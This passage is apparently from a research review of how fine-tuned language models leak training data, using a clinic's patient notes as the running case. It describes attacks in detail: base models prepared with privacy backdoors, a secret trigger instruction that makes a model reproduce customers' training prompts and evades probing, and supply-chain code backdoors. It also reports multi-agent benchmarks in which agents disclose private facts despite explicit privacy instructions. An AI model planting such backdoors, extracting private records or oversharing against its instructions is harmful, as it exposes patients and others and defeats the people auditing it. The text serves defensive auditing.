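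In a similar test, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public mathematics questions, reproduced several training questions word for word among 100,000 outputs, including a polynomial division. The model followed each question with its own reasoning and an answer. A comparison of each question's probability before and after the reinforcement learning showed that many had become more likely. Some rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, although an attacker would still need hundreds of thousands of attempts to see such a question. The comparison did not include questions outside the training data, so some of the rise may come from learning the general style of the dataset.

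Barbero and colleagues also report verbatim questions from supervised training that had left questions out of the loss, and suggest how this could happen. A training step on the answer *a* changes the log-probability of the question *q* by approximately

$$\eta \, \nabla \log P(a \mid q) \cdot \nabla \log P(q)$$

where *η* is the learning rate and each *∇* term is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that text more likely. If the two directions partly agree, the product is positive and the question becomes more likely too. This is a plausible objection to the claim by Zhang and colleagues that a model can't memorise prompts outside the loss. The team calls it speculation, and there is a simpler possibility. Outputs matched more often when similar examples had also appeared in the model's earlier training, where the loss would normally have covered the whole text.

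For the retraining experiment mentioned earlier, the team first filtered and processed the outputs with Google's Gemini 2.5. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the processed outputs did better than the one trained on the original data on some benchmarks and worse on others.

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
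| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The team suspects that the model followed instructions less well because few of the outputs resembled the examples that teach this skill. Extraction doesn't explain the better GSM8K score as easily, since even a perfect copy of the original data should only have matched the original model's score. Gemini's filtering may have improved the examples, or the difference may be partly chance. The team also trained a model by reinforcement learning, sampled questions from it, and used 57,000 of them to train a new model. The new model performed about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks. These experiments show that a rival can copy much of a model's ability from its outputs, but they don't show how many of the original records the rival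 would recover.

### Would unseen examples also score above 0.95?

A high similarity to a training example is evidence of memorisation only if unseen examples from the same source score lower. Barbero and colleagues do not make this comparison in the main study or its appendices. Their closest test is the baseline with the shorter opening, which tests whether the template matters. The appendices contain pairs of texts at various levels of similarity, and several of these suggest that unseen examples would often score high enough to count as memorised.

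In one pair, the output and the training example are both lists of simple equations to solve. They have no equation in common, yet their similarity is 0.95. In another, both texts ask for a list of integers to be rounded to the nearest power of two. The integers are different, but the similarity is 0.97. The dataset contains many versions of such tasks, so a version the developers had held back would very likely have scored above 0.95 against the others. The size of the dataset also raises the similarity scores, because the best match among 939,000 examples will usually be closer than the best match among a few thousand.

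In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) also compared training records with unseen ones, but used different data and no 0.95 threshold. They randomly split each of three datasets in half, fine-tuned a small Gemma model on one half, and had it write 100,000 new records. They then measured how similar each of the most unusual 5% of the original records was to its nearest output. If the model had reproduced its training records, those records should have been closer to the outputs than the unseen ones. But similarity barely separated the two groups, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.53.

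This could mean that the model had reproduced few records in any form, but the measure also seems to be weak on this kind of data. The team gave another model each training record and had it write a new version. Every output then had a real source, but on two of the three datasets the AUC was still only 0.52 and 0.53. On newspaper comments, which vary more, it was 0.93. Embedding similarity may therefore work well for distinctive prose and poorly for records that share a format, such as clinical notes.

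A close match can also have the wrong facts. In a dataset of invented biographies, one training record described a childcare worker. The closest rewritten text had the same name and job but different parents and a different date of birth. Nie and colleagues had already rejected embedding similarity as a reward because it scored partial matches too highly.

Exact matches of personal details also need to be compared with matches to unseen records. Amin and colleagues searched the fine-tuned model's outputs for details, such as names and account numbers, that belonged to only one record in the whole dataset. In the financial data, they found 492 matches with training records and 271 with records the model had never seen. The two sets of records were about the same size, so roughly 271 of the 492 training matches were probably coincidences too, which leaves about 220 that training can explain.

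The clinic could run this comparison by holding back 500 random notes before it trains the model. After training, its auditor would compare the outputs with the held-back notes and with 500 random training notes. If 8% of the training notes and 7% of the held-back notes had a match above 0.95, nearly all of the matches would come from the clinic's usual style. If the auditor counts matching outputs instead, the two groups have to be the same size, since a larger group offers more chances of a close match.

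### How training data reaches a student model

A firm that wants a cheaper version of the clinic's model might collect 100,000 summaries from that model and train a student model on them. If one of these outputs reproduces Varga's summary, it becomes part of the student's training data. The student can then memorise it like any other text, and the firm may never notice that it has a real patient's record.

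The amount of training text in the outputs depends on how the firm collects them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* compared ordinary requests with the real openings of pretraining documents. At most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of at least 50 tokens when the prompts were ordinary requests, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when they were real openings. So a firm that collects answers to its customers' questions will probably get much less memorised text than one that samples the model without a prompt.

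The text a model memorises best may not appear in its outputs. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that models memorised improbable canaries well but were less likely to repeat them in synthetic text. An auditor who tests for leakage into student models should therefore include canaries that read like ordinary records, because canaries made of random words could make the teacher's outputs look safer than they are.

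*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* measured how much memorised text passes from a teacher model to its student. The team fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web texts and used it to teach 1.4-billion-parameter students. They also trained a baseline model of the students' size directly on the texts. The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the baseline had not. A student trained to match the teacher's token probabilities on the same texts memorised 18 of these, or 0.9%. A student trained on text written by the teacher memorised 50, or 2.6%.

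These low percentages leave out any text that the baseline had also memorised. This is a reasonable way to study what the teacher adds, but it is less suitable for the clinic, because patients' notes are exposed whether or not another model would have memorised them too. The student that learned from the teacher's writing also memorised 673 texts that both the teacher and the baseline had memorised, so in total it could complete 723 of the roughly 3,300 texts that the teacher had memorised, or about 22%. It had learned the continuations from the teacher, since its training data contained only the first 50 tokens of each original.

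That figure is probably high for an ordinary student. The team produced the student's training data by giving the teacher the opening of every text the teacher had trained on, so the output included every passage it had memorised. A firm that asks ordinary questions would not have those openings. Most of the inherited texts were also simple and repetitive, and the study had no matched controls to show how many of them the student could have predicted.

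Passing training data through a teacher model does not always reduce memorisation. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found that student models trained on a teacher's translations memorised more than models of the same size trained on the original data. The students produced 3.4% more exact matches and showed 57% more extractive memorisation, in which a model gives the full translation after seeing only part of the source sentence.

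Both of these studies trained the student on the teacher's own dataset. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* kept the teacher's data out of the student's training, which is closer to the clinic's situation. The team divided a set of 11,000 instructions and answers in half, then trained the teacher on one half and the students on the other. Across six ways of training the student, the best membership test on the teacher's private half had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.83. The tests were weak at identifying individual records, though. For the largest GPT-2 student, they found on average 7.4% of the private records at a false-positive rate of 5%.

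The same study reports that students memorised 11.35% of the samples that the teacher had memorised. This figure is the share of samples for which the student and the teacher reproduced the same number of tokens, out of a possible 32. It is not a recovery rate, because a sample would count even if each model reproduced only three of its tokens, which is too few to recover the record from the student.

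A teacher model's token probabilities can carry information about records that never appear in its text. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* demonstrated this mostly with small networks and with only one large language model, which was trained on synthetic data. The risk for a real clinic is uncertain, but a service that returns only text would at least prevent direct leakage through token probabilities.

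Some newer methods give the teacher private information on purpose. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities at each step. The teacher may also be given a reference answer that the student doesn't get. For example, the clinic could give the teacher both the notes and the doctors' summaries, while the student gets only the notes.

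In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such students reveal which records they were trained on. For each record, they sampled eight answers from the student and compared the probability the student gave each token with the highest probability given by any of eight reference models. The reference models were trained the same way on other records. Across fifteen students, the mean AUC was 0.875. The usual test, based on the student's loss on the reference answer, was close to useless. Its AUC for one mathematics model was 0.516, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the leak.

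The attacker in this study must already have the whole record, including the reference answer, so the attack recovers no text. The result also doesn't prove that the private answers caused the leak. The student had trained on the prompts of the member records but not on those of the non-member records, which could account for some of the signal. A researcher could separate the effects of the prompts and the answers by training students on the same prompts with different reference answers.

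A student model's good performance is weak evidence that it has memorized any of its teacher's training records. In the *Memorization Dynamics* study, an OLMo 2 student had a validation loss of 3.44, close to its teacher's 3.41 and well below the 3.67 of a baseline trained directly on the data. Yet the student could complete only 0.09% of the training texts word for word, compared with 8.90% for the teacher. A rival can therefore copy most of a model's usefulness while acquiring few of its training records. The clinic has to test a student directly for its patients' details, preferably with canaries that appeared only in the teacher's training data.

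## Risks from whoever trains the model earlier or later

The clinic controls only one stage of its model's training. A supplier trained the base model, and a contractor may later train the fine-tuned model again for another customer. The supplier can prepare the base model so that it leaks the records the clinic fine-tunes it on. The contractor can make those records easier to extract without seeing them, and possibly without meaning to.

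### Early work on prepared base models

Earlier attacks of this kind required the attacker to add records to the victim's training data, which is difficult when an organisation selects its data carefully. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to move the attack to the base model. The attacker lists records that a customer might hold, trains a language model to memorise them all, and then publishes the model. Fine-tuning reinforces the model's memory of the records that the customer has, while the model tends to forget the others, which makes membership inference much easier. A supplier could use this attack to find out whether Ines Varga's note was in the clinic's data, but would need the text of the note in advance.

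Wen and colleagues tested this on a small clinical language model, using invented records that each linked a patient's name to a rare disease. At a false-positive rate of 1%, membership inference identified 2.4% of the training records when the base model was ordinary and 93.3% when it was prepared. The prepared model would also have looked like the better choice, because its loss on clinical text before fine-tuning was 1.42, versus 5.01 for the original.

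The attack is only partly robust to methods such as LoRA, although the survey describes it as robust. On another set of personal data, the attack found 87.4% of the training records after full fine-tuning and 32.6% after LoRA, which is still far above the 2.0% for an ordinary base model with LoRA.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, altered a model's weights so that fine-tuning copies individual examples into them and later updates do not overwrite the copies. They reconstructed dozens of examples from image models and from BERT, an early text model, including nearly perfect copies of short questions. The attack required the attacker to read the fine-tuned weights and the customer to train the whole model as a classifier. With only queries to the model, Feng and Tramèr could still tell with certainty whether a chosen example was in the training data.

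Differential privacy puts a provable limit on how much any one training record can influence the model. Developers often choose a loose limit because they expect real leakage to be far below it. But when Feng and Tramèr prepared the base model, the leakage they measured came close to the limit. A clinic that doesn't trust the supplier of its base model therefore needs a strict limit.

In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025) prepared a base model using unlearning, which normally makes a model forget a record by raising its loss on it. They reasoned that training on slightly altered copies of a text reduces overfitting, so raising the loss on such copies should increase it. Their attacker knew the first fifth of each record and tried to recover the rest. From a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, they recovered 177 of 500 news summaries with the prepared base model and 93 with the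 ordinary one. For records of personal data, the counts were 32 and 8. LoRA reduced these counts to 18 and 6 for the news summaries and 5 and 0 for the personal data.

Records that appeared several times were much easier to extract. When each personal record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, the team recovered 402 of the 500 from the prepared model. They don't report a comparable figure for an ordinary model, so repetition alone may explain much of the increase.

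A supplier can also tamper with the code that comes with the weights. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recovered over 98% of the secrets they targeted this way.

### Recovering a customer's prompts

Zhang and colleagues removed the need to know anything about the records in advance. Their supplier never sees the customer's data and can only query the finished model. Before release, the supplier trains the model on its own instruction dataset and also teaches it to respond to a secret instruction by reproducing a prompt from that dataset. After the customer fine-tunes the model on different prompts, the secret instruction produces the customer's prompts instead of the supplier's.

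If the loss covers the customer's prompts, fine-tuning teaches the model to predict them in the user's turn. Clients of an ordinary service see only the assistant's turn, where such text rarely appears. The preparation for the attack teaches the model to write in the assistant's turn what it would predict in the user's turn.

If the loss skips the prompts, the model learns little about them that the secret instruction could bring out. When the team left prompts out of the loss in an experiment on Dolly, the average agreement between outputs and training prompts fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. Dolly is a public dataset, so the models might have seen it before fine-tuning, but given this drop, most of the recovered text probably came from the fine-tuning.

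The team tested four models from the Qwen and Llama families, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The table gives the agreement on Dolly when the supplier asked for prompts beginning with a word that began some of the training prompts. An exact copy scores 100%, and an output that goes wrong halfway through scores about 50%.

| Model | Ordinary, average | Prepared, average | Ordinary, best of ten | Prepared, best of ten |
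|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4% | 29.8% | 27.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 43.3% | 29.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.7% | 49.2% | 33.0% | 81.3% |

The ordinary models' scores are above zero partly because two texts with the same first word already agree on that word.

In the practical setting, the supplier did not know the opening words of the customer's prompts. It tried up to 300 common ones, discarded those that seemed wrong, and sampled 2,000 outputs for each of the rest. This recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 prompts exactly. The list of common words came partly from Dolly, one of the two test datasets, so the test on Dolly was somewhat easier than a real attack. When the supplier knew every opening word and how many prompts began with it, and sampled 200 outputs per prompt, it recovered 94.9% from Qwen2.5 32B.

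Zhang and colleagues plot the ordinary models' results for these two settings without stating the figures, and describe the gap as substantial. They give both figures for a smaller test on Qwen2.5 7B, which recovered 39.6% of the prompts from the prepared model and 9.1% from the ordinary one. A client who asked the model for its training prompts could therefore get about one in eleven even if the supplier were honest.

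The headline rates measure how much of the training data was recovered, not what share of the outputs was genuine. The 76.3% was scattered among as many as 600,000 outputs, and a real supplier has no copy of the data to check them against, though outputs that recur are more likely to be genuine. The study recovered only prompts and left the answers to later work. The clinic's case notes are probably longer than most of the study's prompts, so the exact rates may not apply to them. However, most errors came near the start of a prompt, so a long note might not be much harder to complete once its opening is right.

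### Defences against a prepared model

Benchmarks would not have revealed the preparation. Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.3% on the knowledge test MMLU with and without it, and followed instructions slightly better with it.

Zhang and colleagues then tried probing, in which the customer asks the fine-tuned model for its training prompts in ordinary words and checks whether it produces too many. This worked when the probe was similar in meaning to the secret instruction, recovering 26.7% of the prompts from the prepared model and 4.6% from the ordinary one. But when the team prepared another model with a meaningless string as the secret instruction, the same probe recovered only 6.2%, while the supplier could still recover 35.9%. Probing can catch a supplier who uses a meaningful instruction, but a model that passes may still be prepared.

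More training made the leak worse. Average agreement rose from 10.5% after one pass through the customer's data to 62.9% after ten. The team concludes that extra training does not remove the preparation. The results also suggest that training less could be a partial defence, which the team did not pursue. After two passes, agreement was 11.8%, below the 13.4% for the ordinary model after five passes in the main experiment. The two figures come from different runs, so they are a reason for a clinic to test early stopping, not proof that it works.

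Differential privacy almost entirely prevented the extraction but made the model much worse at solving mathematics problems. A Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on such problems without it had an average agreement of 50.9% and solved 14.0% of the test problems. With differential privacy, the agreement was at most 1.3%, but the model solved only 1.2% to 4.6% of the problems, depending on how strict the privacy limit was. Training also took about 1.5 times as much memory and time. Rashid and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Differential privacy reduced the number of recovered records from 19 to 4 at the strictest setting, but raised perplexity on new text from 65 to 100.

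LoRA made little difference to the attack by Zhang and colleagues. Average agreement was 30.6% with LoRA and 29.8% without it for Qwen2.5 7B, and 40.0% and 43.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. LoRA did weaken the two attacks from 2024 and 2025, so its value as a defense depends on how the supplier prepared the model, which the clinic doesn't know. Storing the finished weights at 8-bit precision didn't help either. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data made Llama refuse more of the supplier's requests, but the supplier could get round this by sampling more outputs and discarding the refusals.

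Leaving the prompts out of the loss was the only defense the team tried that stopped the attack without an obvious drawback. It may not stop the methods of Wen and colleagues or of Rashid and colleagues, which don't rely on a chat format.

### When later training revives earlier data

Suppose a contractor takes the clinic's model and trains it on appointment letters from a second clinic. The new model might leak those letters or Varga's diagnosis, which was not in the latest training data. A. Feder Cooper stresses the distinction between these two kinds of leak in the essay *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. An auditor has to test for them separately, with different records and controls.

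Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can reveal data from earlier training, but disputes one prominent measurement of it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. It counted any five-word run from a book that appeared in at least one of 100 outputs per passage. The prompts were detailed summaries of the passages, so a capable model could produce many of these runs by expanding the summary. The paper did not test books published after the models were trained. Cooper also points to an experiment in which GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on synthetic stories, scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the paper treated as almost no extraction. The longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are convincing evidence of memorisation, but the percentages are not.

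Two later studies of personal data include the kind of control that Cooper asks for. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three chat models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 questions about facts such as the birthday of a little-known person. The questions contained no email addresses. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, a public collection that the models had probably seen in pretraining. They had excluded addresses that anyone could guess from the person's name using a common pattern, such as firstname.surname.

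| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after | Listed unprompted before | Listed unprompted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

The last two columns count the real Enron addresses that a model listed when asked for any it knew, without being given a name.

As a control, Zhang and Mireshghallah asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, and the models never produced one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of listed addresses that were real was 82.0% before and 82.2% after, so the model was not just guessing more often. Its refusal rate stayed at 8.78%, and the smallest model's scores on a short knowledge test showed no lasting decline. A developer who checked only ability and refusals before release would have missed the change.

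The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The team reports the version of each model that recovered the most addresses, which tends to inflate the figures. The invented addresses combined part of a name with a two-digit number, so they were almost impossible to guess, but some real addresses may follow less obvious rules that the models became better at guessing. The evidence also covers only email addresses from a single company.

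Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a stronger control in *Sleeping Secrets*. They trained six small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, on pairs of Enron names and addresses, then continued training on Wikipedia text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. The attacker received only this later model. It prompted the model to guess people's addresses, then trained a LoRA adapter on the 50 guesses to which the model assigned the highest probability, without knowing whether any were right. Recall of 100 target addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-2 Medium, it rose from 42% to 63%.

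The team then added the same adapters to a matched copy of GPT-2 Medium that had never trained on the 100 targets. This copy got 13% of the addresses right both before and after, which is the share a model can work out from the names. Since the adapters did not make this copy better at guessing, the rise from 42% to 63% depended on the earlier training.

The attacker did not need the targets' names to build the adapter. When the team used only names that appeared in neither the memorised data nor the test, recall in GPT-2 Medium still rose to 57.3%, and none of the guesses contained a target address. Choosing the 50 guesses at random also worked, but recall was lower, at 53%. Training on the general task of matching names to addresses seems to be enough to recover some of the memorised pairs.

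The method worked much less well when the team paired names with random strings. A patient's diagnosis or insurance number is no more connected to the patient's name than a random string is, so the risk to the clinic may be smaller than these figures suggest. The method also produced almost no gain when the team had suppressed the addresses with an explicit unlearning method, rather than letting them fade during other training. One such model recalled 71.0% before the attack and 71.3% after it.

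Neither study tested a current large model fine-tuned on an organisation's private data. Still, given both studies' results, it is unsafe to assume that an update is harmless just because the new data contains nothing personal.

### Checking where a base model came from

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums for their models and that customers insist on them. Checksums would expose an altered copy of a well-known model uploaded under a similar name, but they give no protection if the original developer is dishonest, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

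The clinic should also find out whether the model needs the supplier's own code to run. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, require such code. Their attack got past code audits, so choosing a model that runs on a standard library from a separate source is safer than relying on a review of the supplier's code.

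Inspecting the weights is not yet a practical alternative. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes agents whose base models contained backdoors that made them misbehave when they met a hidden trigger, even after fine-tuning on clean data. A detector that compared the weights before and after fine-tuning caught every malicious case, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on one benchmark and all of them on the other. These backdoors were designed to control the agents' actions, not to extract training data, but a detector for data theft would have the same problem with false alarms.

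A clean result before fine-tuning is weak evidence too. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents an attack on image models in which the supplier inserts a backdoor and suppresses it before release, and the customer's fine-tuning activates it. The clinic therefore has to repeat its checks on the fine-tuned model. If it uses a hosted service, it can't inspect the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) warns that a provider's backdoor can pass normal quality checks and that the client can't detect it without knowing the trigger.

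The clinic can fine-tune two base models from unrelated suppliers on the same data, with the same canaries, and compare how much they leak. This could expose the kind of preparation that Wen and colleagues studied, because that preparation also affected records the attacker had not chosen. Membership inference found 66.4% of those records, compared with 4.9% for an ordinary model. The comparison would probably miss a model that leaks only in response to a secret instruction. The clinic can't rule that out by testing, so it should exclude the prompts from the loss even when it trusts the supplier.

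### Retesting after every update

An audit applies only to the version of the model that the auditor tested. Later training can raise leakage, as in the two studies of email addresses. It can also lower leakage, as fine-tuning did for the postcodes in the hospital letters that Szep and colleagues studied. The clinic can't predict from the content of the new data whether leakage will rise or fall.

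The clinic should keep a fixed set of canaries, real records and matched controls, and run the same prompts with the same settings on every version so that the results are comparable. The set should include records from every round of training. Even if an update contains only opening hours and parking directions, the clinic should still test the new version on the patients' notes. The auditor should query the deployed service as well as the stored weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* points out that a provider might serve a different model from the one the client believes it is using.

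Once a partner hospital or contractor has the weights, the clinic can no longer test every version of the model. Before releasing the weights, the clinic can train one copy on harmless facts and another on the model's own predictions about invented patients, then repeat the extraction tests on both. If either copy reveals canaries that the original did not, the weights contain more training data than the first audit found, and the clinic should assume that any recipient could recover it.

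## Testing for leakage in a system of several agents

The tests described so far query one model at a time. In a team of agents, other agents pass on the clinic model's replies, store them and combine them with their own information. A detail from Ines Varga's note could reach the insurer's agent even if that agent never queried the clinic's model.

In a system of several agents, leakage means that a detail from someone's record reaches an agent that had no right to it. A report of a leak should state whose record the detail came from, which source supplied it, which channel carried it, and which agent received it. For example, Varga's diagnosis might come from the model's weights and reach the booking agent in a message from the research agent. The auditor has to establish the source, because the weights are only one of the four possible sources.

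Whether an agent has a right to a detail depends on its task. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) allowed a private item only if two experts both thought the task probably required it. Their typical scenario had 29 private items, of which the agents needed three. People also differ in what they consider private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) takes its privacy labels from individual survey responses, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another. The clinic should list the permitted details for each agent before the test. Otherwise, the auditor will decide what counts as a leak after seeing the results.

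### Messages, tool calls and logs

A check of the final answer covers only one of the seven leakage channels that AgentLeak distinguishes. The others are messages between agents, inputs to tools, outputs from tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. In one audited healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

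The team wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. They ran each one on five models from 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. The table gives the share of the 4,979 valid pairs of runs in which at least one private item leaked.

| Channel | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
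| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

With two agents, the system as a whole leaked more, although its final answers leaked less. In 2,076 runs, a message or memory entry contained a leak but the final answer did not. A check of final answers would have missed these runs, which made up about 60% of the roughly 3,430 that leaked anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the missed share of violations as 41.7%, but that is the share of all runs, including those with no leak.

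Tool calls and logs were no better. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents sent private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and the logs contained private data even more often. Filtering the final answers can make leakage elsewhere in the system harder to notice. In another test, a filter cut leakage in final answers from 48% to 1% but left the rate in messages and memory at 31%.

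These rates measure oversharing, so an unnecessary detail that a coordinator sends its worker counts as a leak even if both belong to the same organisation and no outsider sees the message. Attacks made little difference to the messages, which leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind of attacker. A separate test of four agent frameworks found rates of 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the absence of attacks in that test, but their own figures contradict this. The choice of scenarios may matter more, so the clinic shouldn't expect any of these percentages to apply to its own system.

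About 82% of the detected leaks were paraphrases that only a language-model judge recognised. On a set of labelled examples, the judge missed 7.4% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the clean examples. The clinic can find a numeric code with a text search, but it needs a judge to find a reworded diagnosis, along with an estimate of the judge's error rates.

An action can also reveal a secret that no message mentions. If the booking agent reserves a place for Varga at a diabetic foot clinic, anyone who sees the reservation can infer that she has diabetes. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train agents to avoid this by comparing two versions of a situation that differ in a single private fact. An auditor can make the same kind of comparison by running the team many times with Varga's real diagnosis and many times with a different one. If the pattern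 of reservations changes, the reservations reveal something about the diagnosis.

Agents often disclose private facts even when their instructions forbid it. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025) contains 158 tasks for two to four agents, such as negotiating a salary or matching organ donors to patients, with private facts in each agent's profile. GPT-4o disclosed private information in 59.9% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50.5%, despite explicit privacy instructions. The tasks were designed so that an agent that withheld everything could not complete them.

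### How far a secret travels

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, tested whether the pattern of connections between agents affects leakage. They gave one agent, the target, a synthetic private document, such as an adoption certificate with a child's name, date of birth and identifier. They told another agent, the attacker, to collect information as if the team's shared task required it. The model had often refused an openly hostile version of these instructions. The other agents worked on the task, and each agent could read only its neighbours' replies.

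Teams of four, five or six agents ran for up to ten rounds in six network shapes. A complete network connects every agent to every other. A star connects all the agents to one hub, and a star-ring also links the outer agents in a circle. The score was the share of private items that appeared in the attacker's last message or that a judge model could infer from it. These are the averages for six agents.

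| Network | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Star-ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

Dense networks leaked most with the first two models. The pattern was weaker with GPT-4o and absent with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini leaked most in a tree, but the differences between its networks were hardly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

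The distance between attacker and target seems to explain most of the effect of the network's shape. In a chain of six Llama agents with the target at one end, an attacker next to the target recovered 21.8% of the items. The share fell to 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3% as the attacker moved further away. Among the placements that the study lists for this model, leakage between neighbours was about 22% to 31% in every shape. The main reason a complete network leaks most is therefore that every other agent is next to the target. The clinic's risk depends mainly on which agents can exchange messages directly with its model.

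Most of the leakage happened in the first two or three rounds, and the total hardly grew after the fourth. Dates and places leaked most, names rarely leaked, and official identifiers such as social security numbers almost never did.

The score omits items that the attacker received but did not repeat in its last message, and any items that reached one of the innocent agents. Both are leaks if the recipient had no right to the item, so scoring a log of every message would probably give higher leakage rates.

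### Answers that are harmless one by one

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies secrets that no single agent holds. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second can match them to purchases, and the third has insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he is worried about his heart.

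They built 119 scenarios with both sensitive and harmless questions, all of which required information from several agents. The attacker received a correct plan for combining the answers, so the results are closer to an upper limit on the attacker's success than to what an unaided attacker would achieve. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of sensitive questions the attacker failed to answer, and the second is the share of harmless questions it answered correctly; higher is better for both.

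| How the defending agents decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1%, 68.9% | 34.1%, 65.9% | 70.5%, 63.6% |
| With a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8%, 64.4% | 39.1%, 73.9% | 92.1%, 64.0% |
| Also estimating what the questioner has learned and wants | 88.8%, 57.1% | 96.6%, 52.9% | 94.2%, 61.6% |
| Each agent votes several times on its own | 97.1%, 57.4% | 92.7%, 61.0% | 81.1%, 65.6% |
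| Agents share their histories and vote together | 86.5%, 70.2% | 89.9%, 69.7% | 88.0%, 66.3% |

Reasoning alone did not enable Qwen3 or Gemini to tell sensitive questions from harmless ones. With Qwen3 as the defender, the attacker failed on 31.1% of each kind. Many of those failures may have been ordinary mistakes rather than refusals.

Estimating the questioner's intentions protected far more secrets but also blocked many harmless questions. Having the agents share their histories and vote, with any one agent able to block an answer, gave a better balance for Qwen3 and Gemini. GPT-5 did about as well with only the list and the past questions. The best combination of model and defence both protected the secret and answered the matching harmless question in only 61.8% of cases.

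Every defence except plain reasoning relied on a list of sensitive combinations, which the clinic would have to write in advance. The clinic can't foresee every combination of details that would identify a patient. Shared histories also give each defending agent a record of what the others disclosed, and that record is itself sensitive.

### Evidence about secrets in the weights

All four studies put the secret in text that an agent could read, such as its prompt, its profile or a data table. None of them tests whether an agent reveals records stored in its weights. *Loose Lips* (2026), a more recent benchmark for teams of agents, similarly puts the private information in user memories.

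As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which one agent in a team recovers another agent's fine-tuning data. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) surveys work available up to 10 November, and the nine studies it classes as direct evidence all concern memory. The survey covers agents that serve one user, so it is only indirect evidence that no such experiment exists. The closest experiment on fine-tuning data is in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, where the attacker queries a single bot.

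In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) tested conversations closer to those that agents have, although they studied pretraining data and only one model at a time. They held ten-turn conversations with three older open models that had been pretrained on the Enron emails. In some conversations, a search tool added Wikipedia passages to every question. They counted an email address or phone number as a leak only if it appeared nowhere in the model's input at that turn. In their main experiment, this rule excluded 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks. Nearly all of those excluded were addresses from the attacker's first message.

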